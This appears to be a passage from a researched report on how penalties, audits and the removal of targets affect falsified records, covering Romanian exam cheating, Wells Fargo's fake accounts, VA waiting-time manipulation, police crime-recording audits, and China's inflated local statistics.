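The national pass rate fell from 81% in 2009 to 48% in 2011, partly because a 2010 change to the exam removed some very easy marks. Cameras accounted for about 9.5 percentage points of the fall and lowered the average score by 0.31 standard deviations. Counties without cameras tended to be poorer, and the comparison included adjustments meant to correct for this. Scores did not fall on an oral exam in Romanian that had no effect on the final grade, so weaker pupils are unlikely to explain the drop.

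The effect of the threats is harder to isolate. Written scores dropped sharply in 2011 even in counties without cameras, which Borcan and colleagues read as evidence that fear of punishment worked. But the whole country faced the threats at once, so there was no unthreatened group to compare it with. Parents and outside organisations had also gained the right to supervise the exam that year. Markers may have become stricter, and staff in counties without cameras may have believed that the authorities were watching them more closely.

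Neighbouring Moldova introduced the two measures a year apart. Its pass rate fell from above 90% to 88.3% after it threatened punishment in 2012, then to 68.3% after it made cameras compulsory in 2013. This suggests that threats achieve little when detection is unlikely, although Moldova's threats were also less credible because it had not held a comparable series of trials. Neither country tried cameras without threats, so cameras may have worked only because people feared punishment if they were filmed cheating. New York's central marking relied much less on fear, but the exams and forms of cheating differed too much to show which reform would work better in the same place.

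Cameras cut the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points among poor pupils and by 8.1 points among the rest. The gap remained when Borcan and colleagues compared pupils with similar earlier grades, and cameras also reduced the share of poor students admitted to an elite university. The researchers had expected poor pupils to gain from the crackdown, since they could least afford bribes. The most likely explanation is that a pooled bribe had let everyone in the room cheat, including those who could not contribute. Richer pupils could still bribe an examiner in private, where there was no camera.

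## What did the penalties on Wells Fargo and its executives change?

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, used to judge its success partly by how many products it sold to each customer. Thousands of employees raised this figure by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo has since paid more than $5 billion over the misconduct, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) limited the bank's growth for seven years, and one senior executive pleaded guilty to a crime. As in Atlanta, the misconduct had largely ended before the heaviest penalties came.

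### Eight products for every customer

The sales targets went back to the 1990s, when the bank's chief executive, Richard Kovacevich, launched a campaign called "Going for Gr-Eight". Staff had to push each customer to hold at least eight of the bank's products, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025). Executives called the branches "stores", as Sweet (2025) recalls in *Wells Fargo let out of the doghouse as Fed lifts restrictions*. Employees could earn bonuses for meeting their targets and risked losing their jobs if they sold too little.

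An employee short of sales could open another account in an existing customer's name and move some of the customer's money into it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2016) that customers often paid fees or other charges as a result. Staff also ordered cash cards without permission and enrolled customers in online banking under invented email addresses such as "noname@wellsfargo.com".

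In 2016, Wells Fargo's own analysis found more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank raised the estimate to about 3.5 million the following year. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the method behind these figures, and American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* concludes that the true scale will probably never be known.

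### Dismissals without a change of targets

Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years, while the targets stayed in place. Yet the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, alleged that the misconduct ran from 2002 until October 2016 (OCC 2020).

The dismissals may have prevented some misconduct, but they did not end it. One reason may be that an employee who cheated was unlikely to be caught. According to prosecutors cited by Banking Dive, the bank investigated only the most extreme 0.01% to 0.05% of employees whose activity it had flagged as suspicious. Some employees who reported colleagues lost their own jobs. But employees could not hide a missed target, and those who replaced dismissed staff faced the same targets.

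Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's former chief risk officer, sees the number of dismissals as evidence that misconduct was rare. The bank dismissed 5,300 people in five years across 6,000 branches, or about one per branch every six years. But that figure includes only the people the bank caught, and American Banker reports that executives took steps that kept the number down.

After the scandal broke in 2016, Wells Fargo abandoned its sales culture. Employees without sales targets have much less reason to invent sales, so this change probably did more than the threat of punishment to stop the false accounts. The first fines, hostile press coverage and a congressional hearing all came within a few weeks, and any of them could have pushed the bank to act.

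### From $185 million to $3 billion

The Los Angeles Times had reported on sales abuses at the bank before the city attorney of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. Russ Anderson says the OCC had given the abuses little attention until the city sued. She has an interest in blaming the regulator, but the first federal fines did come more than a year after the lawsuit.

In September 2016, the CFPB fined Wells Fargo $100 million, its largest penalty to that point, and ordered the bank to compensate the victims in full. *Prepared Remarks of Richard Cordray Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* puts the total at $185 million, including fines from the OCC and Los Angeles. That was about $90 for each of the two million suspect accounts, or roughly three days of profit at the bank's 2025 rate. A company that expected nothing worse could have treated such a fine as a business expense, much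 as parents in Haifa may have treated the charge for late pickups.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, went much further in February 2020. Wells Fargo agreed to pay them $3 billion, about $860 for each of the 3.5 million accounts in the later estimate. It admitted to pressuring employees with unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the bank also admitted to two crimes, identity theft and creating false bank records, and that $500 million of the payment was for investors harmed by the scandal.

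The $3 billion settlement included a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges against a company that pays and reforms. The bank had to cooperate with any continuing government investigations during that time. Such an agreement gives a company a reason to behave while it could still be prosecuted. But the settlement cannot have stopped the misconduct, which by the government's account had ended more than three years earlier.

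Customers also received money through settlements and compensation. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* includes these payments in its total of more than $5 billion for the accounts scandal, of which the 2016 and 2020 penalties made up about $3.2 billion.

### A limit on growth

Between those two penalties, in February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in total assets it held at the end of 2017. No bank had previously faced such a limit, known as an asset cap.

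The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but only within that total. A bank's assets include its loans, investments and cash, so even a new deposit adds to them. To expand one line of business, Wells Fargo had to shrink another. It planned to reduce corporate deposits, for example, and expected the cap to lower its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018).

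The cap on Wells Fargo's growth had no end date, and it cost the bank more the longer it took to satisfy the Federal Reserve, whereas a fine costs the same however the company behaves after paying it. The cap also restricted growth, the goal that had led the bank into misconduct. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve said the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks.

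The cap was partly a form of incapacitation, since it kept a badly run bank from growing. Employees in existing branches still had the means to open false accounts. To address that, the Federal Reserve relied on the reforms it required before it would lift the cap. The bank had to strengthen its board's oversight and its risk management, and an outside review had to confirm the improvements. Four directors also left the board.

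National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* reports that while the cap was in force, the assets of Bank of America and Citigroup grew by 44% and those of JPMorgan Chase by 76%. Had Wells Fargo grown by 44%, it would have reached about $2.8 trillion, more than $850 billion above its limit. We can't attribute the whole gap to the cap, because the bank might have lost business over the scandal anyway. A larger bank is also not always more profitable, but the lost growth may well have cost more than the fines. By 2025 the bank was also spending $2 billion a year on risk and controls, so two years of that work cost more than the 2020 settlement.

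The Federal Reserve would not lift the cap until the reforms and the outside review were complete, so it lasted until June 2025, when the governors voted unanimously to remove it. The Federal Reserve (2025) said the bank had made "substantial progress" but kept the rest of the 2018 order in place. It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review, and noted that the work had taken nearly a decade (Federal Reserve, 2026).

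No public enforcement action still in force against Wells Fargo in March 2026 concerned the false accounts. The one that remained was a September 2024 agreement in which the OCC required better controls against money laundering. American Banker counted it as a remaining enforcement action. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) counted only consent orders, and the OCC calls this one a "formal agreement", so the two reports can both be right. The Federal Reserve's statement covers only its own order, so it can't confirm either count.

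### Had the bank really changed?

The day after the Federal Reserve announced the end of the cap, Warren and Waters urged it to reverse the decision. They wanted it to keep or lower the cap until the bank had a clean record, and preferred to see the bank broken up. Their letter listed three actions by regulators in the previous nine months. The first was the OCC's agreement on money laundering. In December 2024, the CFPB sued Wells Fargo and two rivals for failing to protect customers from fraud on Zelle, a payment network. The SEC then fined the bank's investment advisers $35 million in January 2025 over their handling of clients' cash.

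These cases are a reason to doubt that the bank managed all its risks well, as the 2018 order required. They are weaker evidence that it had returned to opening false accounts, and the Zelle lawsuit accused two other large banks of the same failings. The letter also describes an earlier episode that is closer to the old misconduct. During the pandemic, while the cap was in force, the bank paused the mortgage payments of as many as 1,600 customers without their consent.

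The letter's most worrying evidence came from an April 2025 report by the Committee for Better Banks, a group of current and former bank employees. In it, 84% of the branch workers surveyed said they worried about pressure to meet sales goals. The report also alleged that the bank had laid off staff who handled complaints of misconduct, or encouraged them to downgrade the allegations. A union set up the committee and was trying to organise the bank's workers, so those who responded may have been unhappier than most. Their worry also doesn't prove that staff were opening false accounts. But similar pressure came before the last scandal, and weaker handling of complaints would make a new one harder to detect.

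The timing of the decision also raised suspicions. Regulators ended seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo in the first five months of 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Regulators may have become more lenient, or years of work may have finished at the same time. Two facts favour the second explanation, at least for sales practices. Wells Fargo announced in February 2024, under the previous administration, that the OCC had ended its 2016 order on how the bank sold its products. Michael Barr, who had led the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks until January 2025, voted to lift the cap, although he said the bank had more to do.

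Warren and Waters complained that the Federal Reserve had justified its decision in a "vague two-page order", and asked for five years of its examination reports. Their request was reasonable, because regulators can see the bank's internal records but the public has to trust the regulators' judgement. An independent survey asking a random sample of customers whether they had authorised their accounts would test more directly whether the old misconduct had returned.

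### What the executives lost

The OCC pursued 11 former executives. Eight settled between 2020 and 2023, and the other three fought their cases. The table shows how much each had to pay, according to the OCC's announcements and reports by American Banker and Banking Dive.

| Former executive | Penalty agreed or first imposed | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
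| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the retail bank | $17 million | $17 million |
| Six others who settled | $8.7 million in total | $8.7 million in total |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for the retail bank | $10 million | Nothing |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

In January 2025, the OCC (2025) found that Russ Anderson had played down the misconduct and given its examiners false or misleading information, and that the two auditors had failed to detect and report the problem properly. All three appealed. The agency settled with the auditors that April and with Russ Anderson later in the year. The settlements totaled less than 1% of the $18.5 million it had imposed on the three. The agency also dropped Russ Anderson's ban from banking. Under the final order, which the OCC (2025) published in November, she may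 work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the order. All 11 of the regulator's cases are now closed.

The Wells Fargo executives who held out paid the least, whereas in Atlanta the defendants who refused a deal received the harshest sentences. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who had first heard the three cases in the OCC's tribunal system, suspected that the agency expected to lose in the federal appeal courts, which had become less sympathetic to such tribunals. Russ Anderson's lawyers said the case had never had merit. The bank's insurance paid for the defence of all three, which may have cost more than $100 million. Few junior employees could have fought for so long. Even so, Russ Anderson said the case had hung over her family for nine years and that she had feared bankruptcy.

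Stumpf and Tolstedt fared worse, with both receiving bans from the banking industry. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The charge concerned a May 2015 memo that she helped prepare and knew the OCC would see. The memo did not mention that 1,000 to 1,200 employees a year were losing their jobs or resigning during investigations of sales misconduct.

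Prosecutors asked for a year in prison for Tolstedt, but Judge Josephine Staton imposced three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, plus a $100,000 fine and 120 hours of community service. According to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*, the bank also took back about $65 million in shares and options, and Tolstedt paid more than $21 million to the OCC and the SEC. She had earned more than $100 million at the bank. Timothy Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf as chief executive and left in 2019, later sued the bank for roughly $34 million in pay that he said it had wrongly withheld. He lost, according to Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*.

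The prosecutor and the judge disagreed about how to deter other executives. The prosecutor argued that a prison term was especially important because the authorities rarely discover and punish this kind of misconduct. Becker's model supports that argument. Judge Staton replied that holding more people accountable would deter better, and that she would not make one defendant "bear the weight of this entire scandal". The research on street crime supports her view. But prosecutors charged nobody else, so she could sentence only this defendant.

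The 5,300 dismissed employees lost far less money than Tolstedt, but many probably had much less to fall back on. McNeil also sympathised with branch workers whom the bank had fired for missing their sales goals, some of whom may have missed them by refusing to cheat. He thought they would find the auditors' fines "laughable". It is fairer to compare the workers' treatment with the auditors' than with Tolstedt's, because she lost most of what the bank had paid her. Still, the bank dismissed junior staff for years before any senior executive faced a penalty.

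### Were other banks deterred?

The CFPB said in *Hundreds of thousands of accounts secretly created by Wells Fargo Bank employees* that its 2016 fine should "serve notice to the entire industry" about the risks of poorly monitored sales incentives. It is unclear whether other banks took notice. Russ Anderson maintains that sales practices at Wells Fargo were no different from those elsewhere, but she was defending her own record. Even if she is right, we learn only how common the misconduct was before the penalties.

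A later fine against another bank would not by itself show that deterrence had failed, because the fine might be for accounts falsified before Wells Fargo was penalised in 2016. Regulators often act years after the event, and in 2020 they penalised Wells Fargo for conduct going back to 2002. To test for deterrence, researchers would need to know when the false accounts were opened, and to compare banks that kept their sales targets with banks that dropped them. Otherwise, a fall in false accounts might be due only to the end of the targets.

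In October 2024, the OCC also limited the growth of another bank, TD Bank, and fined it $450 million over failures in its controls against money laundering. Other banks now have more reason to believe that a regulator would impose an asset cap. But the TD Bank case did not involve sales targets, so it is not evidence of whether the Wells Fargo cap deterred false accounts.

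## What happens when hospitals and police forces falsify their own records?

Patients and crime victims seldom see the entry that a hospital or police force makes about them, so they can rarely tell when it is false, whereas a Wells Fargo customer could find a false account on a bank statement. After a scandal over falsified waiting times at hospitals for US veterans, Congress made it easier to dismiss staff, but auditors were still finding serious errors in the waiting times years later. In England and Wales, inspectors repeatedly checked police crime records against what the public had reported, and the records became much more accurate.

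### How a 60-day wait became zero

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest hospital systems in the United States. In 2011 it set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days and wrote the goal into managers' performance contracts.

The official wait was the number of days between the patient's "desired date" and the appointment, regardless of when the patient called. A scheduler had to ask when the patient wanted to come in, enter the answer as the desired date and then book the appointment. Counting from the desired date made sense for someone who wanted a check-up in six months' time, but one employee entered both dates, and nobody else could easily verify what the patient had said.

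Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March and wants to see a doctor as soon as possible, but the first opening is on 30 April. The table shows how the methods that staff in Phoenix, Arizona, described to investigators in 2014 would apply to this example.

| What the scheduler does | Desired date entered | Recorded wait |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 1 March | 60 days |
| Enters the first opening as the desired date | 30 April | 0 days |
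| "Fixes" a long wait by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date | 20 April | 10 days |
| Keeps the patient's details on paper in a desk | None yet | None yet |

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reported interviews with 79 Phoenix employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had used the wrong desired date, which produced a false wait of zero days. Eleven had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to. Twenty-eight had printed out patients' details or received printouts, which staff kept in their desks for days or sometimes weeks.

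About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list for primary care. Investigators found more than 3,500 others waiting who were not on it, many of them on unofficial lists. Those left off the official list might never have received an appointment. According to The Washington Times (2014), schedulers tried to book one man three months after he had died.

A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general identified 40 patients who died while on the official list in the year to April 2014, then widened the review to 3,409 patients. Delays had seriously affected the care of 28 of them, six of whom had died. The investigators could not establish that poor or late care had caused the deaths.

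The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal" and claimed improvements the evidence did not support. Executives and senior clinical staff knew that schedulers were breaking the rules. The VA's regional office had reported violations in Phoenix in January 2012 and May 2013. The veterans' organisation IAVA (2014) counted 18 inspector general reports since 2005 on scheduling problems nationwide. Yet in 2013 a senior VA official waived that year's requirement that hospital directors certify compliance with the scheduling rules.

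By August 2014, the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 sites and found that manipulation was common throughout the VA system, not just in Phoenix. The VA's acting head had already removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts after an interim report in May.

### Two laws that made dismissal easier

In July 2014 Congress passed the Veterans Access, Choice, and Accountability Act, which the president signed in August. It set aside $10 billion for private care for veterans who faced a wait of more than 30 days or lived more than 40 miles from a VA facility. It also barred the VA from using waiting times to decide hospital directors' bonuses. Both measures reduced the incentive to falsify records, because hospitals could send some patients elsewhere and directors no longer earned bonuses for reporting short waits.

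The same law let the VA dismiss senior executives quickly. An executive had seven days to appeal to an administrative judge, who had 21 days to decide, and nobody could review that decision. Helman, whom the VA dismissed in November 2014, challenged the procedure. The Justice Department stopped defending it in 2016, and in 2017 a federal appeal court ruled that the Constitution did not allow such a junior official to make the final decision.

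Congress tried again in June 2017 with the VA Accountability and Whistleblower Protection Act. The act extended fast dismissal to ordinary employees, lowered the standard of evidence on appeal and barred the appeals board from reducing penalties. Courts narrowed this law too. In 2020 they ruled that the VA could not use the new powers for conduct before the law took effect, so it could not use them against anyone for falsifying waiting times in 2014. In 2021 they ruled that the VA had to show that misconduct was more likely than not, and to weigh the usual mitigating factors, such as an employee's past record. In 2023 the VA stopped using the law's fast procedure for ordinary employees.

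### Few punishments and unreliable figures

Few people lost their jobs over the falsified waiting times. Documents the VA gave Congress in April 2015 showed that it had punished eight people and dismissed only one of them. More dismissals followed in Phoenix in 2016. In Phoenix alone, 30 schedulers had told investigators that they entered wrong dates. Many of them were probably following orders and did not deserve dismissal, but the managers who gave such orders could see that the risk was small. The 2017 law did little to change that. Two years after it passed, the inspector general found that the VA had used it to remove only one senior executive.

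Criminal cases were rarer still. VA Office of Inspector General (2017) describes an investigation in Phoenix in which agents obtained employees' computers and the contents of 365 boxes of documents. Helman pleaded guilty in 2016, but to failing to disclose gifts from a lobbyist, and she received probation. The gifts were also the main reason an administrative judge had upheld her dismissal. He found that the VA had not proved its case against her over the waiting lists. In Augusta, Georgia, a jury convicted a VA manager, Cathedral Henderson, of making false statements after he ordered staff to close veterans' unmet requests for outside care, and he received 27 months in prison.

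These cases suggest why prosecutions were so rare. Gifts and orders to close hundreds of files leave evidence, such as receipts. But a clerk could have entered a wrong desired date to deceive, because they misunderstood a confusing rule, or because a supervisor told them to, and a prosecutor has to prove which.

Later audits give little reason to trust the VA's waiting-time figures. One published in 2017 estimated that 36% of appointments for new patients at VA hospitals in the mid-Atlantic region involved a wait of more than 30 days, while the VA's own system showed about 10%. By then the VA had changed the rules on when a wait began, so some of the gap may have come from honest confusion. In 2022 the inspector general warned that the VA calculated waits inconsistently and did not explain them clearly to the public. The Government Accountability Office put VA health care on its list of high-risk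 programmes in 2015, and it was still there in 2025.

This evidence does not show that staff were still lying as widely as in 2014. Removing the target probably made them less likely to lie, as it did at Wells Fargo. But the VA had not found a way to produce waiting times that outsiders could rely on, and having the power to dismiss staff did not change that.

### How a robbery becomes a theft

Police can improve their crime figures with much less effort than it takes to reduce crime. If a man shoves a woman and takes her phone, this is robbery, because he used force. An officer who leaves out the shove can record it as a theft, which in many places counts as a less serious crime or does not appear in the headline figures. If the officer writes that she lost the phone, no crime is recorded. An officer can also discourage her from making a report, or leave the crime unrecorded.

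Police can have honest reasons to change a crime's category. Witnesses change their accounts, and camera footage may show that an incident happened differently. This makes falsification hard to prove in a single case. It is stronger evidence when nearly all the changes make crimes look less serious.

Much of the pressure comes from a management system called CompStat, which the New York City Police Department introduced in the 1990s. Department staff map recent crimes, and senior officers question each local commander about the latest figures in front of colleagues. The aim is to spot patterns quickly and send officers where they can do the most good. But the commanders who have to explain a rise in robberies also supervise the people who decide whether a crime is recorded as a robbery.

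The criminologists John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers in 2008. Of roughly 300 who had served under CompStat, more than 100 said the pressure had led to unethical changes to crime reports. New York counted a theft as a major crime only if the property was worth more than $1,000, and some respondents described colleagues who searched eBay for lower prices to bring a theft below that limit. Many officers again reported manipulation in a later survey of nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks. The surveys show that the practice was not confined to a few people, but they can't be used to estimate how many reports were false, because retired officers with a grievance may have been keener to reply.

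Insiders who reported falsified records could suffer for it. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors and told investigators that his precinct was hiding crimes. In October 2009, police took him from his home to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days. The city later paid him $600,000 to settle a lawsuit.

After whistleblowers came forward, the police commissioner appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors to review the figures. It reported in 2013 that the department already audited each precinct's reports. The remaining errors, however, tended to record crimes as less serious than they were, and might have had an appreciable effect on some crime rates. The committee wanted more checks of emergency calls against crime reports. Auditors who look only at written reports can find a robbery labelled as a theft, but not one that nobody recorded.

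### One crime in five

For its report *Crime-recording* (2014), HMIC, the official police inspectorate, examined all 43 local police forces in England and Wales. It took incidents that the public had reported, decided which ones the national rules required the police to record as crimes, and checked whether the force had done so.

According to Russell Webster's *Why can't we record crime accurately?*, police forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. They had failed to record about a third of reported violent crimes and about a quarter of reported sexual offences. In the first set of forces alone, HMIC had found 14 rapes that officers had not recorded.

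Not all of this was falsification. In the NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), the chief constable who spoke for police leaders on the subject blamed workload, a "target culture", poor supervision and misunderstanding of the rules. The government had scrapped its last national police targets in 2010, but many forces kept their own. The inspectors could not tell how many of the missing crimes officers had left out to meet a target and how many they had missed because they were busy.

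From 2016 the inspectorate audited every force again, published a grade for each and returned to those that had done badly. Its estimate of the share of reported crimes that forces recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of the early 2020s. The unrecorded share fell by about 60%, from 19.5% to 7.6%.

A large national survey provides independent evidence of this improvement. Each year it covers crimes that people have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In the years after 2014, violent crime rose steeply in police records, but the survey showed no comparable rise. Better recording explains much of the difference. Forces had accepted figures that made them look worse, which is the opposite of what gaming would produce.

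It is harder to say how much the inspections themselves achieved, because they covered every force and left no comparison group. In January 2014 the national statistics regulator had withdrawn its quality mark from the police figures, after a London police officer, James Patrick, told Parliament that colleagues were manipulating them. Forces also trained their staff and strengthened central checks. Still, some of the improvement came soon after an inspection. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* singled out Kent and Merseyside for their quick changes.

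Progress could be reversed, as it was at Greater Manchester Police. In 2020 inspectors estimated that the force had failed to record about 80,000 crimes in a year, a worse performance than at the previous inspection. The chief constable resigned as a result but was not prosecuted. The inspectorate placed the force under special monitoring, which ended in 2022 after improvements. Without the repeat inspection, the decline might have gone unnoticed for years.

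### The dispute over Washington's figures

In August 2025, President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, and took temporary control of its police. City officials replied that crime was already falling, and federal investigators began to examine whether the police had manipulated the figures. The accuracy of the crime statistics had become a political question, which is relevant to interpreting the inquiries that followed.

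The city's police had already suspended a district commander accused of changing statistics. A former sergeant sued police leaders in 2020, alleging that they misclassified offences, and the case settled in 2025.

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight police commanders for *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), which accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to keep certain crimes out of the daily public report. That report covered only nine categories of crime. One commander said he had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which was one of the nine, but his superiors told him to call it endangerment with a firearm, which was not. Another had found break-ins recorded as unlawful entry and theft, although the written accounts described burglaries.

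Smith held crime briefings five days a week, up from one. A commander whose district had about 13 robberies in a short spree had to stand up first and explain them. The commander recalled feeling, "I swear I did not commit them." Others testified that Smith moved people who brought bad news. Smith announced her resignation a few days before the report came out.

Democrats on the committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. Their report, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), quoted commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade crimes and said they needed accurate data to decide where to send officers. One pointed out that a commander who hid crimes would lose staff to other districts. All eight commanders agreed that crime had fallen since 2023.

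The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. One commander told the committee that people feared a transfer if their numbers rose, but that he had not felt pressure to change classifications. Crime may have fallen while some officers exaggerated the fall. But the Republicans had not published the full interviews, so readers had to rely on extracts each party had chosen.

Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney in Washington, said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She concluded that officers had misclassified a "significant number" of the reports, which made crime look lower than it was, but that their conduct was not criminal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.

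A leaked draft of her office's findings gave less support to the commander's example of the shooting. According to House Oversight Democrats, prosecutors found ten cases of aggravated assault that should have counted as assault with a dangerous weapon, but only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which belonged in that category. These figures cover only some offences, so they don't rule out wider downgrading. We also don't know how prosecutors chose the reports, so we can't calculate a citywide error rate from their findings.

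The police then investigated their own staff. In May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, put 13 officers on leave but gave no details of the findings. "No one was fired," he said, though some had been told they were on leave "pending termination", KEYT reported. A lawyer for one of the officers argued that revising reports was common practice and that the investigation had wrongly caught some officers, according to SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. By late July, 11 were still on leave and two had left the department, according to *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026).

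### Why nobody in Washington could check

The most useful inquiry was the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). It found that the police generally would not have noticed a false record, and it did not try to settle who was guilty.

Until 2013, a separate unit compared each offence category with the officer's written account. Its staff did not report to patrol commanders, and they could send a report back for correction. The department closed the unit that year, and the job fell to district commanders and their supervisors, whose results the figures measured.

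The computer system made things worse by letting authorised users change the crime category on an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. The system logged each change, but no one had the job of reading the logs. Some interviewees said that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they wanted, and that there was no safe way to report this.

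In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three burglary calls under a single case number, believing that they concerned the same event. This came to light only because the dispatcher questioned it, and the police eventually recorded three burglaries. The inspector general treated the instruction as a mistake, but a supervisor could give the same instruction to hide two burglaries on purpose.

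The inspector general did not test whether past figures were accurate, so the report does not establish whether the department falsified them. The police accepted all five recommendations, including a new independent review unit, which they expected to be fully running by the start of 2027. However, they objected to one element, a regular comparison of emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. They argued that call operators do not apply the criminal code, so the two will often differ for good reasons. The inspector general replied that a difference need not mean an error and asked them to reconsider.

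A call about a "robbery" may turn out to be something else, as the police say. Inspectors in England and Wales dealt with this by reading a sample of cases and deciding for themselves what the rules required. Without a similar check, Washington's new unit may catch a burglary that an officer has labelled as unlawful entry but miss one that no officer wrote up.

### Rare punishment and repeated audit

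Comparing the VA with the English and Welsh police does not clearly show whether punishment or audit works better. The VA punished so few people that its experience provides little evidence about what frequent punishment would do, and research on deterrence suggests that a small chance of even a severe penalty rarely works. The VA also had auditors, who had been reporting false waiting times for nine years before the Phoenix scandal.

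VA managers could carry on with the 14-day goal even after audits showed that schedulers were breaking the rules. In England and Wales, by contrast, inspectors published an accuracy figure for each force, and forces knew they would return to measure it again. A chief constable could improve that figure only by recording more of the crimes reported to the force, so the audits counteracted the pressure from the targets. To game the audit as well, forces would have had to alter the original logs of what the public had told them.

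The VA had no equivalent log. Patients gave their desired date only in conversation with a scheduler, and if the scheduler entered a different date, an auditor had to reconstruct the true one from other documents. Dismissing the scheduler would not have recovered the original date. If a system had automatically stored the date of each patient's first request, auditors could have compared it with the official wait, whether or not anyone was punished.

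## Has China's campaign against false local statistics worked?

Local leaders in China, like Washington's police commanders, have had power over the records their superiors use to judge them. The central government has responded with tougher laws, party discipline, inspections and a new way of calculating provincial output. The strongest evidence of success is on air pollution, where automatic monitors replaced local reports. The evidence on economic output is much weaker, and some counties were still inventing figures in 2026.

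### Careers that depend on growth

The central government sets a national growth target, and provinces, cities and counties set their own. Officials at each level largely decide the careers of those below them, and growth has long counted heavily in those decisions. Local governments also collected the data behind GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. A mayor who needed a higher growth figure could pressure the city's statistics office, because the city controlled its staff and budget.

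Three northern regions have admitted to false or inflated figures. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning said that local governments there had fabricated fiscal data between 2011 and 2014. A year later, Inner Mongolia disclosed that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Binhai, a development zone in Tianjin, cut its 2016 GDP by about a third, though part of that cut came from a change in which companies it counted. A new leader can benefit from writing down a predecessor's figures, because later growth looks better when measured from a lower base.

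### How much of the growth was real?

The provinces' combined GDP exceeded the national figure by 5% to 6% between 2003 and 2016, according to *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, a summary from the NBER, a US economics research organisation. Some of the excess could be honest double counting of companies that work in several provinces. But the National Bureau of Statistics knew that local reports were unreliable and adjusted them before calculating the national figure.

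Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, tested whether those adjustments were large enough. On the production side, they traced the whole gap between local and national GDP to industrial output. They then re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which are costly to inflate because a company that reports imaginary sales may owe tax on them. They also used, as a check, local indicators that officials had less reason or ability to manipulate, such as electricity use and the brightness of city lights in satellite images.

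Both methods suggested that the bureau had corrected too little after 2008. Chen and colleagues estimated that true growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate. Over six years, an economy growing at 8% a year would become 59% larger, but one growing at 6.2% would become only 43% larger.

No single indicator is a perfect substitute for GDP. An economy that shifts from steel to software, for instance, needs less electricity for each yuan of output, so weak electricity growth could make accurate GDP figures look false. Tax receipts can change because collection improves. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the estimates end in 2016, before most of the reforms, so they can't show whether the reforms worked.

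### Tougher laws and party discipline

China adopted its Statistics Law in 1983 and changed it in 1996, 2009 and 2024, according to *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a site that follows the national legislature. The 2009 version already threatened officials with "severe punishment", the Taipei Times (2009) reported. In 2024, a spokesperson for the legislature conceded that fraud continued "despite repeated sanctions", according to Dunya News.

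The 2024 amendment was meant to make leaders answer for the fraud they encouraged. Trivium China's *Lawmakers aim to better combat data fraud* (2024) reported that the draft barred local officials from ordering subordinates to falsify data and held local leaders responsible for fraud in their area. NPC Observer's *September 2024* (2024) explains that the amendment also raised fines for firms and other organisations that supply false data or obstruct an investigation.

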